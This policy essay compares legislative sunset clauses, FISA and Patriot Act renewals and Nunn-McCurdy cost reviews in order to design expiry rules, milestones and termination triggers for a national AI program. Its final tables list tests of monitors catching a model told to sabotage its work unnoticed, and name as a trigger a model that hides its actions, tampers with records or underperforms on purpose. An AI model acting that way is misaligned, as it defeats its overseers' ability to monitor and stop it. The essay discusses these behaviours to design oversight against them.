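A legislature cannot use an ordinary law to bind its successors, because a later law overrides an earlier one. The Texas Sunset Act limits each renewal to 12 years, but it is an ordinary law, so legislators could raise the limit to 20 years or remove it. Similarly, if a law banned a program from ever being renewed, a future Congress could repeal the ban and renew the program in a single bill. Only a constitution can bind future legislatures, and amending the US Constitution to control a research program is not realistic.

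A sunset clause changes what happens if legislators do nothing. *After the sunset* (Fagan, 2013) identifies this default as the difference between temporary and permanent laws. This default matters because a bill is much easier to block than to pass.

Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 30% chance of wanting to end a program. Ignoring veto overrides, a repeal needs all three to agree, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. With a sunset clause, the program continues only if all three want it to, so the probability that it ends is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

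Real closure rates are far lower because the three would not decide independently, and because opponents often drop their objections in exchange for changes to the program. Supporters can also put the renewal into a bill that nobody wants to block. Texas legislators, for example, routinely pass a "safety net" bill that extends a long list of agencies at once.

In 2019 that safety net failed. Legislators disagreed about when to move the state plumbing board to another department, and the House voted down the bill, 88 to 57. The Sunset Commission's vice chair had told members that the board would survive anyway. Three hours later he told them he had been wrong, but they rejected the bill again, as The Texas Tribune's *Texas plumbing board and laws abolished after legislative strife* (2019) recounts. Less than three weeks later, Governor Greg Abbott issued an executive order suspending the board's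 expiry until May 2021, because the state needed licensed plumbers to repair damage from Hurricane Harvey. A sunset clause for an AI program would have to rule out extensions by the president to prevent the same outcome.

### What makes an expiry date credible

Quandt's Archbridge summary recommends a separate vote for every renewal and no automatic extensions. Those rules help only if legislators can accept the consequences of voting no. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was about to expire. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate, threatened to hold up its renewal unless legislators acted on property taxes and a "bathroom bill" regulating transgender Texans' bathroom use. The Texas Tribune's *Here's everything you need to know about the must-pass "sunset" bills* (2017) quotes a former Sunset Commission director who warned that anybody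 could call themselves a doctor if the board closed. The governor had to call a special session, where the House voted unanimously to renew the board and other expiring agencies, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

The Medical Board's expiry date was useful as a threat in that dispute because nobody wanted the board to close. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that temporary laws should be the rule in some policy areas but warns of a "potential political dark side". Using an agency's expiry date as leverage can be one example.

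An AI program could easily end up in the same position if its expiry also stopped the guards' pay, the monitoring of deployed models or services that hospitals rely on. Congress could avoid this by letting only dangerous activities, such as training new models, expire and by funding security and safety work separately. Members with doubts could then vote against renewal without causing an emergency.

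Legislators also need time and expert staff. Under Alabama's first sunset law, the House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours in 1977, and did so again the next year. Tennessee matched the effort to the agency, spending 6,000 hours on its mental health department and fewer than 50 on four small farming boards. The Texas reviewers can attend closed meetings, read privileged files and issue subpoenas through the commission. Reviewers of an AI program would need at least that much access, plus staff who can test the models.

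Staggered expiry dates keep the number of reviews manageable. Texas spreads its reviews of 131 agencies over 12 years, or about 22 every two years. A single AI program could also have staggered dates, with one for its contracting powers and another for its authority to train models, so that Congress could refuse to renew one without closing the whole program. But managers could then shift work from an expiring part to one with years left. Common Cause recommended reviewing related programs together for a similar reason, so that legislators could see overlaps and merge programs.

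### How long should the term be?

State sunset terms usually run from four to twelve years, and states have tended to lengthen them to reduce the workload. Colorado went from six years to ten in 1981. Long terms suit agencies that change slowly. In Texas, three years pass between the deadline for an agency's self-evaluation and its final closure. That delay matters little for a plumbing board, but an AI program would have replaced the models described in its self-evaluation several times before it closed.

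A two-year term looks better for a national AI program. Each Congress sits for two years, so each would have to vote on the program once and could not leave the decision to the next. Two years also leaves time for a review of three to eight months and a proper debate. Because the term is so short, contractors would probably insist that their costs be guaranteed, and someone would still need the power to pause the program between votes.

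## What happens when national security powers expire?

Surveillance powers are a closer comparison for a national AI program than state licensing boards. Agencies use them in secret, and supporters can argue that people will die if the powers end. Since 2001, Congress has set expiry dates for several of these powers and has usually renewed them. In June 2026 it let the most important one expire, but the surveillance continued.

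That power was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It let intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect the messages Americans exchange with targets, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Most of the arguments over renewal have been about these searches.

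### Eighteen years of renewals

Section 702 grew out of a surveillance program that had no expiry date because it was not created by statute. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration collected communications outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), whose procedures it considered too slow. The program became public in 2005, and the administration then asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret, to authorize it. By May 2007 the court was insisting on approving each target. Officials complained of an "intelligence gap", and that August Congress passed the Protect America Act, which was meant to last 180 days and expired in February 2008. Five months later Congress passed Section 702, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts.

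| Law | Length | New expiry date | What opponents won |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 (enactment) | 4½ years | End of 2012 | Yearly court approval of the rules for targeting and handling data |
| December 2012 | 5 years | End of 2017 | Nothing |
| January 2018 | 6 years | End of 2023 | Court orders for some FBI searches in ordinary criminal cases |
| December 2023 | Under 4 months | April 19, 2024 | More time to negotiate |
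| April 2024 | 2 years | April 20, 2026 | New limits on FBI searches and a shorter term |
| April 2026 | 10 days | End of April 2026 | More time to negotiate |
| April 2026 | 45 days | June 12, 2026 | More time to negotiate |

The 2024 renewal changed the most. Its supporters advertised 56 reforms. Citizens for Renewing America, an advocacy group, repeated that number in a fact sheet but complained that the bill still lacked a warrant requirement. FBI staff now need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval to search for an American, and must write down their reasons. Only the bureau's deputy director can approve a search for a politician or a news organization. The act also banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. An amendment to require warrants failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

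But the count of 56 is a poor measure of what opponents won, because the agencies also gained powers. The act let them collect information on drug trafficking and search the data to vet foreign travelers. It also widened the group of companies that the government can compel to help. The group came to include almost any service provider with access to communications equipment, with exceptions that include hotels, homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that this covered a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations, but other commentators thought the change was minor. A renewal opens the whole law to amendment, so supporters of the power can also use it to seek changes.

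### Why the surveillance outlived the law

By spring 2026, Congress could agree only on the two short extensions. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Democratic support for renewal collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Seven Senate Republicans had also voted to block debate on a bipartisan deal (Bullis, 2026, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*). A last attempt at a temporary extension failed because members of both parties opposed it, and Section 702 expired on June 12.

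The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains why the collection did not stop that night:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, which sets out how the agencies will choose targets, protect Americans' data and search what they collect.
2. The surveillance court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. Lawmakers and congressional aides say that it last did so in March 2026. The order itself was still secret when the law expired.
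3. Under that approval, the government sends directives to communications companies, which must then hand over their customers' messages.
4. A transition clause in the 2008 law keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until its own expiry date. A transition clause lets activity already authorized continue for a time after the underlying power expires.
5. The companies must therefore still comply. The court can hold them in contempt if they refuse, and the law still protects them from liability if they obey.

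The Brennan Center calculates that the current approval runs until March 17, 2027. That is 278 days, or about nine months, after the expiry date.

Some lawmakers feared that companies would go to court and stop supplying data in the meantime. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) found that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. One precedent is the surveillance court's 2008 ruling that directives issued under the Protect America Act still bound companies after that law had expired.

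Once the approval runs out, the government will generally need a court order for each target, which requires showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Agencies could not realistically do that for 350,000 people, so much of the program would stop when the transition period ends.

Even then, the work might return under another authority. Six days before the expiry, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about surveillance targets the country might lose. They asked him to have the intelligence agencies find other ways to watch those targets and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would reconstitute the work under an arrangement like that of 2001, when the executive branch relied on its own claims of authority.

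### Putting the renewal in the defense bill

In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy bill. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had described this plan to Politico. As of November 18, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal, and Section 702 was still expired in early December.

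Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than six decades, which makes it an attractive place for a renewal that might fail on its own. To oppose renewing Section 702, a member would have to vote against the whole bill, including its provisions for the troops. Negotiators can also add the renewal at the end, when members can only accept or reject the package. In December 2023, Congress used the defense bill to extend Section 702 for four months.

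The timing of the renewal matters as much as its terms. Democrats won both houses in November, and the new Congress sits in January. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the program, wants Congress to act before then because, he told The Hill, "it's going to be a very different 702" that passes next year. Opponents expect the same, and in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a coalition of 27 groups asks congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of all must-pass bills. Senator Ron Wyden, who fought Total Information Awareness in 2003, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

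### The Patriot Act's expiring provisions

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and kept an expiry date on the other two, one covering business records and the other covering wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. A third temporary power, from a 2004 law, allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group. Congress renewed all three in 2010 and 2011, sometimes for only a few months.

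From 2006, the surveillance court secretly allowed the National Security Agency to use Section 215, the business records provision, to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. These records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The public and many members of Congress did not know about the program when Section 215 came up for renewal in 2010 and 2011, so those deadlines gave them no chance to debate it.

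Edward Snowden, a contractor at the agency, leaked the program's existence in June 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized it. The provisions expired on June 1, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them until December 2019 but ended bulk collection after a six-month transition. After that, phone companies would keep the records, and the government would need court approval to request specific ones.

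This is probably the best example of a deadline producing reform. Supporters of the surveillance needed a new law, so they had to accept terms they might otherwise have blocked. But the deadline was not enough by itself. Earlier ones had passed without reform, and this one worked once people knew what the government was doing. A sunset clause for a secret AI program would have the same weakness unless someone had to tell legislators, before each vote, what the program had built and what its safety tests had found.

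Congress extended the three powers again in late 2019 through a stopgap spending law, and they expired on March 15, 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, but Trump threatened a veto and neither version became law. An exception let the government keep using the powers for investigations that began before the expiry date, and for offenses that began or occurred before it.

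This exception can last much longer than Section 702's transition clause. A Section 702 approval lasts a year at most, but an investigation of a large terrorist group can stay open for decades. The equivalent exception for an AI program would cover any model whose development began before the expiry date. Developers often build a new model from an older one, so managers could describe almost any future work as a continuation of an old project.

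### Why Congress usually renews

Secrecy makes it hard to argue against a security power. McDaniel reported that, by the government's count, over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on information from Section 702. Outsiders can't check how much of that information mattered or whether the agencies could have obtained it another way. Officials also said that bulk telephone records had helped to stop terrorist plots. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the classified evidence in 2014, it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The same board considered Section 702 valuable. Its review of the telephone records program shows why a legislature needs reviewers who can see the classified evidence, though the board later lost most of its members.

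Legislators also fear blame. If Congress ends a power and an attack follows, voters will blame Congress whether or not the power would have prevented it, but they may never notice if it renews a power that does little. Officials encourage this fear. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) quotes a Justice Department official who said that letting Section 702 expire, with China increasing its spying, would be "a grievous mistake". The three officials who wrote to Congress in November 2026 warned that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad. Officials defending an AI program would warn that China was about to win the race, and their evidence would probably be classified too.

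Members of Congress can renew an expiring power without a separate vote on it by attaching the extension to a must-pass bill. Congress has extended both Section 702 and the Patriot Act provisions this way.

Many civil liberties groups reply that renewal is when they get results. The Congressional Research Service agrees that Congress has generally used renewals to amend Section 702. The number of FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Part of the fall came from the FBI's own earlier rules, which the 2024 act wrote into law. Goitein argues that the true number may be much higher, because the FBI has failed to track all its searches. Even so, the FBI cut its reported searches by more than 90% while Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702.

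Leverage of this kind depends on a believable threat to let the power lapse. In June 2026, Guariglia made that threat for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026), which said Congress should add a warrant requirement or let Section 702 expire. The transition clause made such threats safer to carry out, because members could vote no knowing that the collection would continue, and this may be partly why the power expired. But it also weakened the threats by removing most of the pressure to reach a deal before March 2027.

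For an AI program, a lapse that changes nothing for nine months would be a serious defect. If a worrying capability doubled every six months, as in the earlier example, it would almost triple in that time. Managers could also get a year's approval for their largest training run shortly before the law expired, then finish the run afterward.

### What an AI program's expiry clause would have to say

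An AI program's sunset clause should therefore state what happens to work already under way, instead of letting each approval continue until it expires. A plain-language version, with illustrative time periods, might read as follows.

1. All approvals to train models end on the expiry date, whatever later date they carry. Nobody may use program money or computers to start a training run or to train an existing model further. Operators must stop any run in progress within 72 hours, save its current state and place that copy under guard.
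2. Agencies may not sign, extend or enlarge training contracts after the expiry date, or during the 90 days before it unless Congress has already renewed the program. Existing training contracts end within 90 days after it. The government will pay for completed work and reasonable closing costs.
3. A model already in use may stay in use for up to 180 days, but only for the purposes on a list published before the expiry date. Nobody may retrain it, give it new tools or offer it to new users.
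4. Security, monitoring and safety testing continue under separate funding for as long as the government or a contractor holds the weights.
5. If a termination trigger has occurred, the 180-day period does not apply, and the responsible official must withdraw the affected models immediately.
6. No executive order may extend these periods. Another law may extend them only if it names this clause and gives a new date.

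Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if the 72-hour rule stopped a run and Congress renewed the program a week later, engineers could resume from the last copy. The main drawbacks would be idle computers and lost time. Supporters of a race would object to the delay, and an accidental lapse like the Texas plumbing board's could be expensive. But letting each run finish would give the program one more model after its authority had ended, possibly its most capable yet.

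Deployed models need more time because hospitals or military units may depend on them. Without that time, legislators would face the same threat of immediate disruption that led Texas to rescue its Medical Board. A public list would also stop managers from claiming after the expiry date that every use was essential.

The sixth rule is the weakest because a later Congress could repeal it, or could name the clause as required and still attach the renewal to the defense bill. The House and Senate could adopt rules requiring a separate vote on renewal, but they could also waive them. Naming the program and the new date would at least make the extension easy for other members and reporters to find before the vote.

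## Do milestone reviews stop failing programs?

A milestone review can come sooner than an expiry date, and its outcome can depend on a program's results. In practice these reviews seldom end a program, though they often change it. The best-documented example is the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, which requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when the cost of a major weapon grows too much. Since 2009, the law has also made termination the default for programs with the worst cost growth.

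### How the Nunn-McCurdy Act works

Under the law, officials compare a program's latest unit cost with two earlier estimates. Unit cost is the program's cost divided by the number of missiles, aircraft or other units it will buy. The original baseline dates from about the time the program entered full development, and the current baseline is the most recent approved revision.

| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
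|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

A significant breach requires only a report to Congress. After a critical breach, under the U.S. Code, the defense secretary must find the root cause and estimate what it would cost to finish the program, to finish a modified version or to buy something else. The secretary must then terminate the program unless he or she certifies to Congress, within 60 days of the due date for a detailed cost report, that:

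1. continuing the program is essential to national security;
2. no cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement acceptably;
3. the Pentagon's director of cost assessment has found the new cost estimates reasonable;
4. the program matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it; and
5. its managers are able to control its costs.

The Pentagon can't commit money to the program's major contracts without this certification. A program that survives must restructure, and it loses its latest milestone approval. It needs a new approval before it can sign or extend contracts, except any that officials consider necessary for the restructuring.

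Nunn-McCurdy is formally as strict as a sunset clause, but the head of the department that wants the weapon can save a program with a signature, without a new law.

The second finding is also easier to make than it looks, because it depends on how the military has written its requirement. If the requirement describes one weapon closely enough, nothing else can meet it. A national AI program required to reach AGI before China would be protected from cancellation in the same way, since a slower and safer program would by definition fail to meet the requirement.

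### How often a critical breach ends a program

Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 74 Nunn-McCurdy cost breaches between 1997 and 2009, 39 of them critical, in 47 of the Pentagon's 134 major programs (*Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, 2011). Figures for later years in the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* bring the number of critical breaches to about 52 by 2015.

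The research service names four programs that the Pentagon cancelled after a critical breach: a Navy missile defense system in 2001, an Army scout helicopter in 2008, the VH-71 presidential helicopter in 2009 and a radio for military vehicles. That is about one cancellation for every 13 critical breaches. GAO lists four more programs that ended after a breach of some kind, but it couldn't tell whether the breach was the reason. Even if those four are included, the rate is only about 15%.

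Two of the four cancellations came before Congress added the presumption of termination and two came after, so the presumption made no obvious difference, though four cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Many programs breached again after the Pentagon had certified them. Eighteen of GAO's 47 programs had more than one breach, including the F-35 fighter with three and a missile-warning satellite program with four. Of the 18, only the scout helicopter failed to get a new certification after a critical breach.

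The VH-71 presidential helicopter program had cost close to $3 billion when it ended, and the Navy then started a successor, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2011). The president still needed a helicopter, and a review that finds a program badly run does not remove the demand for what it was meant to produce.

*DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) shows a decline that the law's defenders can cite, from about 5.7 breaches a year between 1997 and 2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. Managers may control costs better when they know that a breach will reach Congress. That was the law's original purpose. Representative David McCurdy expected embarrassment to make officials ask whether a weapon was still worth buying. But the research service found in 2016 that few analysts credited the law for lower cost growth. Other possible reasons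 were tight budgets, better estimates and fewer new programs.

Some reformers want to make the certification harder to give. H.R. 4372, a House bill reproduced by Congress.wiki, would limit the secretary's power to certify a program after a second critical breach. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, would go further. Its *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* proposes that the secretary get explicit approval from Congress to continue a program, either after the first critical breach or after some number of them.

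### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile the United States has kept in silos since the 1970s. The Air Force reported a critical breach on January 18, 2024. On July 8 the Pentagon announced that the program would cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than planned, Janes reported. The program nevertheless "met the statutory criteria to continue", according to a Pentagon statement quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

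The main problem was the silos rather than the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos and much of their equipment, but found that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 officials decided to build 450 new silos. Hadley (2026) reported in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that up to 120 of them may go on land the Air Force doesn't yet own, and that it began a further environmental review in October 2026.

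The Pentagon withdrew Sentinel's development approval, known as Milestone B, which it had granted in 2020. It also withdrew the program's baselines, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026). But development continued. William Bailey, then the Air Force's acting acquisition chief, told Defense Daily that "the work continues on the program" during the restructuring. In fall 2025 the Air Force took the first Minuteman silo offline to prepare for the new missile, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence*.

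Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures still weren't ready in September 2026. On December 5, an official described the new approval as near, according to *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026). By then, almost 29 months after the certification, Sentinel was still in development without the approval that is supposed to come first.

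The decision to keep Sentinel may have been right. The Minuteman force is old, and the delays mean the Air Force may have to operate it through 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to a GAO report quoted by Defense One (2026). The review also found the cause of the overrun and led to a different construction plan, benefits similar to the reforms that sunset reviews have produced in Texas. But if 81% cost growth and an unready design don't stop a program that officials consider essential, the same kind of review is unlikely to stop a race for AGI.

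### How a new baseline hides old growth

Suppose a missile is expected to cost $100 million. Its estimated cost rises by 20%, and officials approve the new figure as the baseline. This happens twice more.

| Estimate | Cost | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | – | – |
| Second | $120 million | 20% | 20% |
| Third | $144 million | 20% | 44% |
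| Fourth | $172.8 million | 20% | 73% |

After three increases of 20% each, the missile now costs 73% more than planned (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728), but no single increase has reached the 25% limit. Each would count as a significant breach, so Congress would be notified, but the Pentagon would never have to justify keeping the program.

Congress responded by adding the test against the original baseline in a law passed for fiscal year 2006. Under that test, the third rise takes the missile past 50% and causes a critical breach. The Pentagon's 2005 cost reports, released after the change, showed 17 breaches, 13 of them measured against original baselines. Eleven programs that previously had no breach now had a significant one.

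A gap remains because officials may revise the original baseline after a critical breach. If Sentinel's new baseline is $141 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, the next critical breach would come at about $176 billion, more than double the roughly $78 billion implied by the estimate before the breach. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Air Force officials were treating $141 billion as a "cap" in September 2025, but officials can raise a self-imposed cap more easily than a statutory limit.

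Safety reviews can go wrong in the same way. If reviewers ask only whether a new AI model is much more dangerous than the last one, small increases in danger can add up to a large one without any model failing its review. An AI program should therefore keep its first safety measurements and compare every later model with them, even after a restructuring.

### Reviews at the Energy Department, NASA and in Britain

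Other governments and agencies review projects at set stages, without waiting for an overrun. No audit seems to have counted how many projects each system has halted, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

The US Energy Department puts its large construction projects through five "critical decisions", from approving the need for a project to approving the start of operations. The third sets the cost and schedule baseline, and the fourth allows construction. In 2007 the department let construction begin on a South Carolina plant that would turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, at an approved cost of $4.8 billion. By 2012 the contractor's estimate was $7.7 billion. The Obama administration later tried to stop the project, but Congress kept funding construction. The department didn't cancel it until October 2018, after choosing a cheaper way to dispose of the plutonium. The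 critical decisions had not provided the political support needed to stop the project.

GAO notes that since 2011 the department's nuclear weapons agency has also had to report cost growth to Congress under a law similar to Nunn-McCurdy. This gives lawmakers another warning, but they had already chosen to continue the plutonium plant despite knowing its costs.

NASA's reviews are called key decision points. The most important comes before a project starts full development, when NASA decides whether to confirm its design, budget and schedule. In 2012 NASA refused to confirm GEMS, a small X-ray telescope, because it expected the mission to exceed its cost limit. This is what a milestone review is meant to do. The telescope was still mostly a design, so NASA had little to write off.

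Under a separate law for NASA projects already in development, if a project's development cost grows by more than 30%, NASA must stop spending on it after 18 months unless Congress authorizes it again. This is close to what the Project On Government Oversight wants for weapons. Congress saved the James Webb Space Telescope this way in 2011, capping its development costs at $8 billion, and raised the cap when the telescope exceeded it. Requiring a vote gives opponents a better chance of stopping a project than a secretary's certification does, but a popular project can still win the vote.

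In July 2024 NASA cancelled VIPER, a lunar rover whose cost had also grown by more than 30%. Engineers had already assembled the rover, which remained available, and in September 2025 NASA hired the space company Blue Origin to take it to the Moon. A trained AI model would be even easier to revive after a cancellation.

Britain introduced gateway reviews in 2001. A small outside team interviews a project's staff at up to six points, numbered 0 to 5, and advises the official responsible. The guidance originally defined a red rating as a need for immediate action, not an instruction to stop. The government kept the reports confidential and fought for years to avoid releasing early reviews of its identity card program. That program ended in 2010 because a new government had promised to abolish it.

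Universal Credit, which combined six British welfare benefits into one, shows what can happen after a bad review. In early 2013 reviewers found serious problems, and the government paused the work for a redesign. In the next year's public ratings of major projects, which normally ranged from green through amber to red, officials gave the program a new rating, "reset". The pause was useful, but the new rating let the program avoid a public judgment of its original plan.

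### When missed milestones ended the money

In August 2006 NASA chose two companies to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. It promised SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million. The companies had to raise the rest of the money themselves, and NASA would pay a fixed amount each time one of them completed an agreed milestone.

One of Rocketplane Kistler's milestones was to raise several hundred million dollars from private investors. The company missed the deadline and still couldn't raise the money after NASA gave it more time. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 after paying $32.1 million. It then held a new competition for the unspent funds and promised $170 million to Orbital Sciences in February 2008. SpaceX's cargo ship reached the station in 2012 and Orbital's in 2013.

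Ending the agreement was easy for several reasons. The milestone was simple to verify because the company either had the money or didn't, and no official had to certify anything about national security. NASA had paid only for completed work, so leaving cost it little. SpaceX was still in the program, other companies wanted Rocketplane Kistler's place, and few people's jobs depended on the agreement. Rocketplane Kistler protested the new competition, but GAO dismissed the complaint because the agreement wasn't a procurement contract.

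Above all, NASA could drop one supplier without giving up the cargo program. An AI program could do the same by paying several laboratories in stages and dropping any that failed a test. That would help against poor performance or weak security at one laboratory, but not if the danger came from the program's goal, because the replacement would be working toward the same kind of model.

Payment by milestone also works less well when the government is the only customer. Rocketplane Kistler's investors could refuse to risk their own money, which gave NASA an outside opinion of the project. A crash program funded entirely by the government would have no private investors, and what the government would owe contractors if it cancelled would depend on how Congress had funded the program.

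### Why people keep funding a failing program

Escalation of commitment is psychologists' term for the tendency to put more money into a failing course of action. Barry Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* describes an experiment in which business students played an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some students chose which part to fund in the first round, and others were told that a predecessor had chosen. When the choice turned out badly, the students who had made it themselves gave the failing part more money in the next round than those who had inherited it.

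In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested how money already spent affects decisions to continue a project. They asked people to imagine an aircraft company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar couldn't detect when a rival began selling a better and cheaper one. About 85% said they would spend the last million to finish the plane. When the researchers mentioned no earlier spending, only 17% said they would spend a million on the same plane.

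These decisions were imaginary, but Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found a similar pattern in real ones. They followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that the banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. Jack Schwartz's cuts to AI at DARPA fit this pattern, since he had just arrived and hadn't started the program. The defense secretary who certifies a weapon may also be new, but much of the advice comes from officials who have spent years defending the weapon.

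Continuing an over-budget program can be the right decision, however. Suppose a program was meant to cost $100 billion and will now cost $180 billion, of which the government has already spent $120 billion. Finishing costs another $60 billion. If the best alternative costs $70 billion, finishing is cheaper, even though nobody would have approved the program at $180 billion. More than half of the Nunn-McCurdy breaches between 2007 and 2015 occurred after production had begun, when finishing is often cheaper than switching to an alternative. A review therefore has to come early if stopping is to be a sensible option.

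It also helps to decide in advance what counts as failure. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people put less money into a losing course if they had first set a minimum result for it. That supports writing down an AI program's milestones before anyone has a model to defend. It is less clear whether a written minimum would survive pressure from a president, a large contractor and several members of Congress, because the experiment did not test that kind of pressure.

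### What an AI program's milestones could measure

A review based on cost and schedule would pass a dangerous AI program that was on time and within budget. Under Nunn-McCurdy, the secretary would never have to justify such a program, and none of the five findings required for a justification concerns the harm the program might do. Reviewers would also have less reason to look closely when the work was going well, although unexpectedly fast progress is one of the things that ought to worry them.

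Unit cost would also be a poor measure of an AI program's spending. A weapons program buys a known number of missiles, but an AI program may train one large model and copy it at almost no cost. If managers used the price of computing as the unit cost, that price would probably fall each year as chips improved, even if total spending doubled.

Choices that have little to do with performance already affect the Pentagon's figures. When it cut an order for small bombs from 24,000 to 12,600, the fixed costs were spread over fewer bombs, and the program had a significant breach even though the price of each bomb fell. Managers of a Marine Corps helicopter program reportedly cut a planned purchase from 105 to 58 in order to avoid a critical breach.

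An AI program would need several metrics that managers couldn't improve by changing the size of an order. These are possible metrics, with illustrative limits.

| What the milestone covers | Test | Result that withholds the next payment |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Reviewers set private problems that the developers haven't seen | The model does no better than ones the government could buy |
| Security | Hired attackers try to steal the model weights | They obtain a copy |
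| Monitoring | Testers tell a model to sabotage its work without being noticed | Monitors miss more attempts than the limit allows |
| Ability to stop | Officials order a shutdown drill without warning | Operators can't halt every run and account for every copy of the weights within 72 hours |
| Cost | Auditors compare total spending with the first approved budget | Spending is 50% over |

If the program failed one of these tests, money would be held back until it fixed the problem. Deciding which dangers should end the program is harder.

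The tests will need replacing, because models improve until an old test no longer distinguishes between them. Managers could then reset the baseline by choosing an easier test or restarting the record. Reviewers could run both the old and new tests on at least one model and publish both results where security allows.

Reviewers would also need protection from the program they were reviewing. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the Pentagon cut its independent weapons testing office and stopped issuing the office's public reports. The Pentagon said this would save money, while critics warned of expensive mistakes. If an AI program's managers control the reviewers' budget, they can weaken a milestone by cutting that budget, even if the milestone's wording stays the same.

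The timing of a review matters as much as its tests. The Nunn-McCurdy process can take 255 days or longer from the day a program manager suspects a critical breach to a certification. A large AI training run could start and finish in that time. It would be better to hold the review before each large run and release the computing time only after the program passes. Stopping the program would then mean not training the next model, which is much easier than persuading officials to give up one they already have.

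## Which risk findings should stop an AI program?

Some findings are too serious to handle by withholding a program's next payment and require a termination trigger. The trigger's drafters must decide what testers will look for and what has to stop if they find it.

### Five possible triggers

The table lists five candidates, with illustrative responses that run from pausing one activity to closing the program.

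| Finding | Evidence | What stops at once | When the program closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The model gives a novice enough help to make a biological weapon, or can do the research staff's work | Training of that model and any larger one | No safeguard withstands testing within a year |
| Serious incident | An AI system causes major harm or breaks into outside computers | Every system with the same model and permissions | A similar incident follows an official fix |
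| Theft of model weights | An outsider has a copy, or operators can't account for one | Transfers of weights and training of stronger models | Hired attackers can still steal the weights a year later |
| Deception of overseers | The model hides its actions, tampers with records or underperforms in tests on purpose | The model's use in research and safety testing | Retrained models do it again and testers can't reliably detect it |
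| No proof that safeguards work | Developers miss a deadline for showing that the risk is below an agreed limit | The next training run or expansion of access | Developers fail again at two later reviews |

Officials could stop all training but let approved models keep running, a middle option between a narrow pause and closure. Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, proposes developing equipment that would limit a data center to running approved models. Hospitals and agencies would keep their services, so officials would have less reason to hesitate before stopping training.

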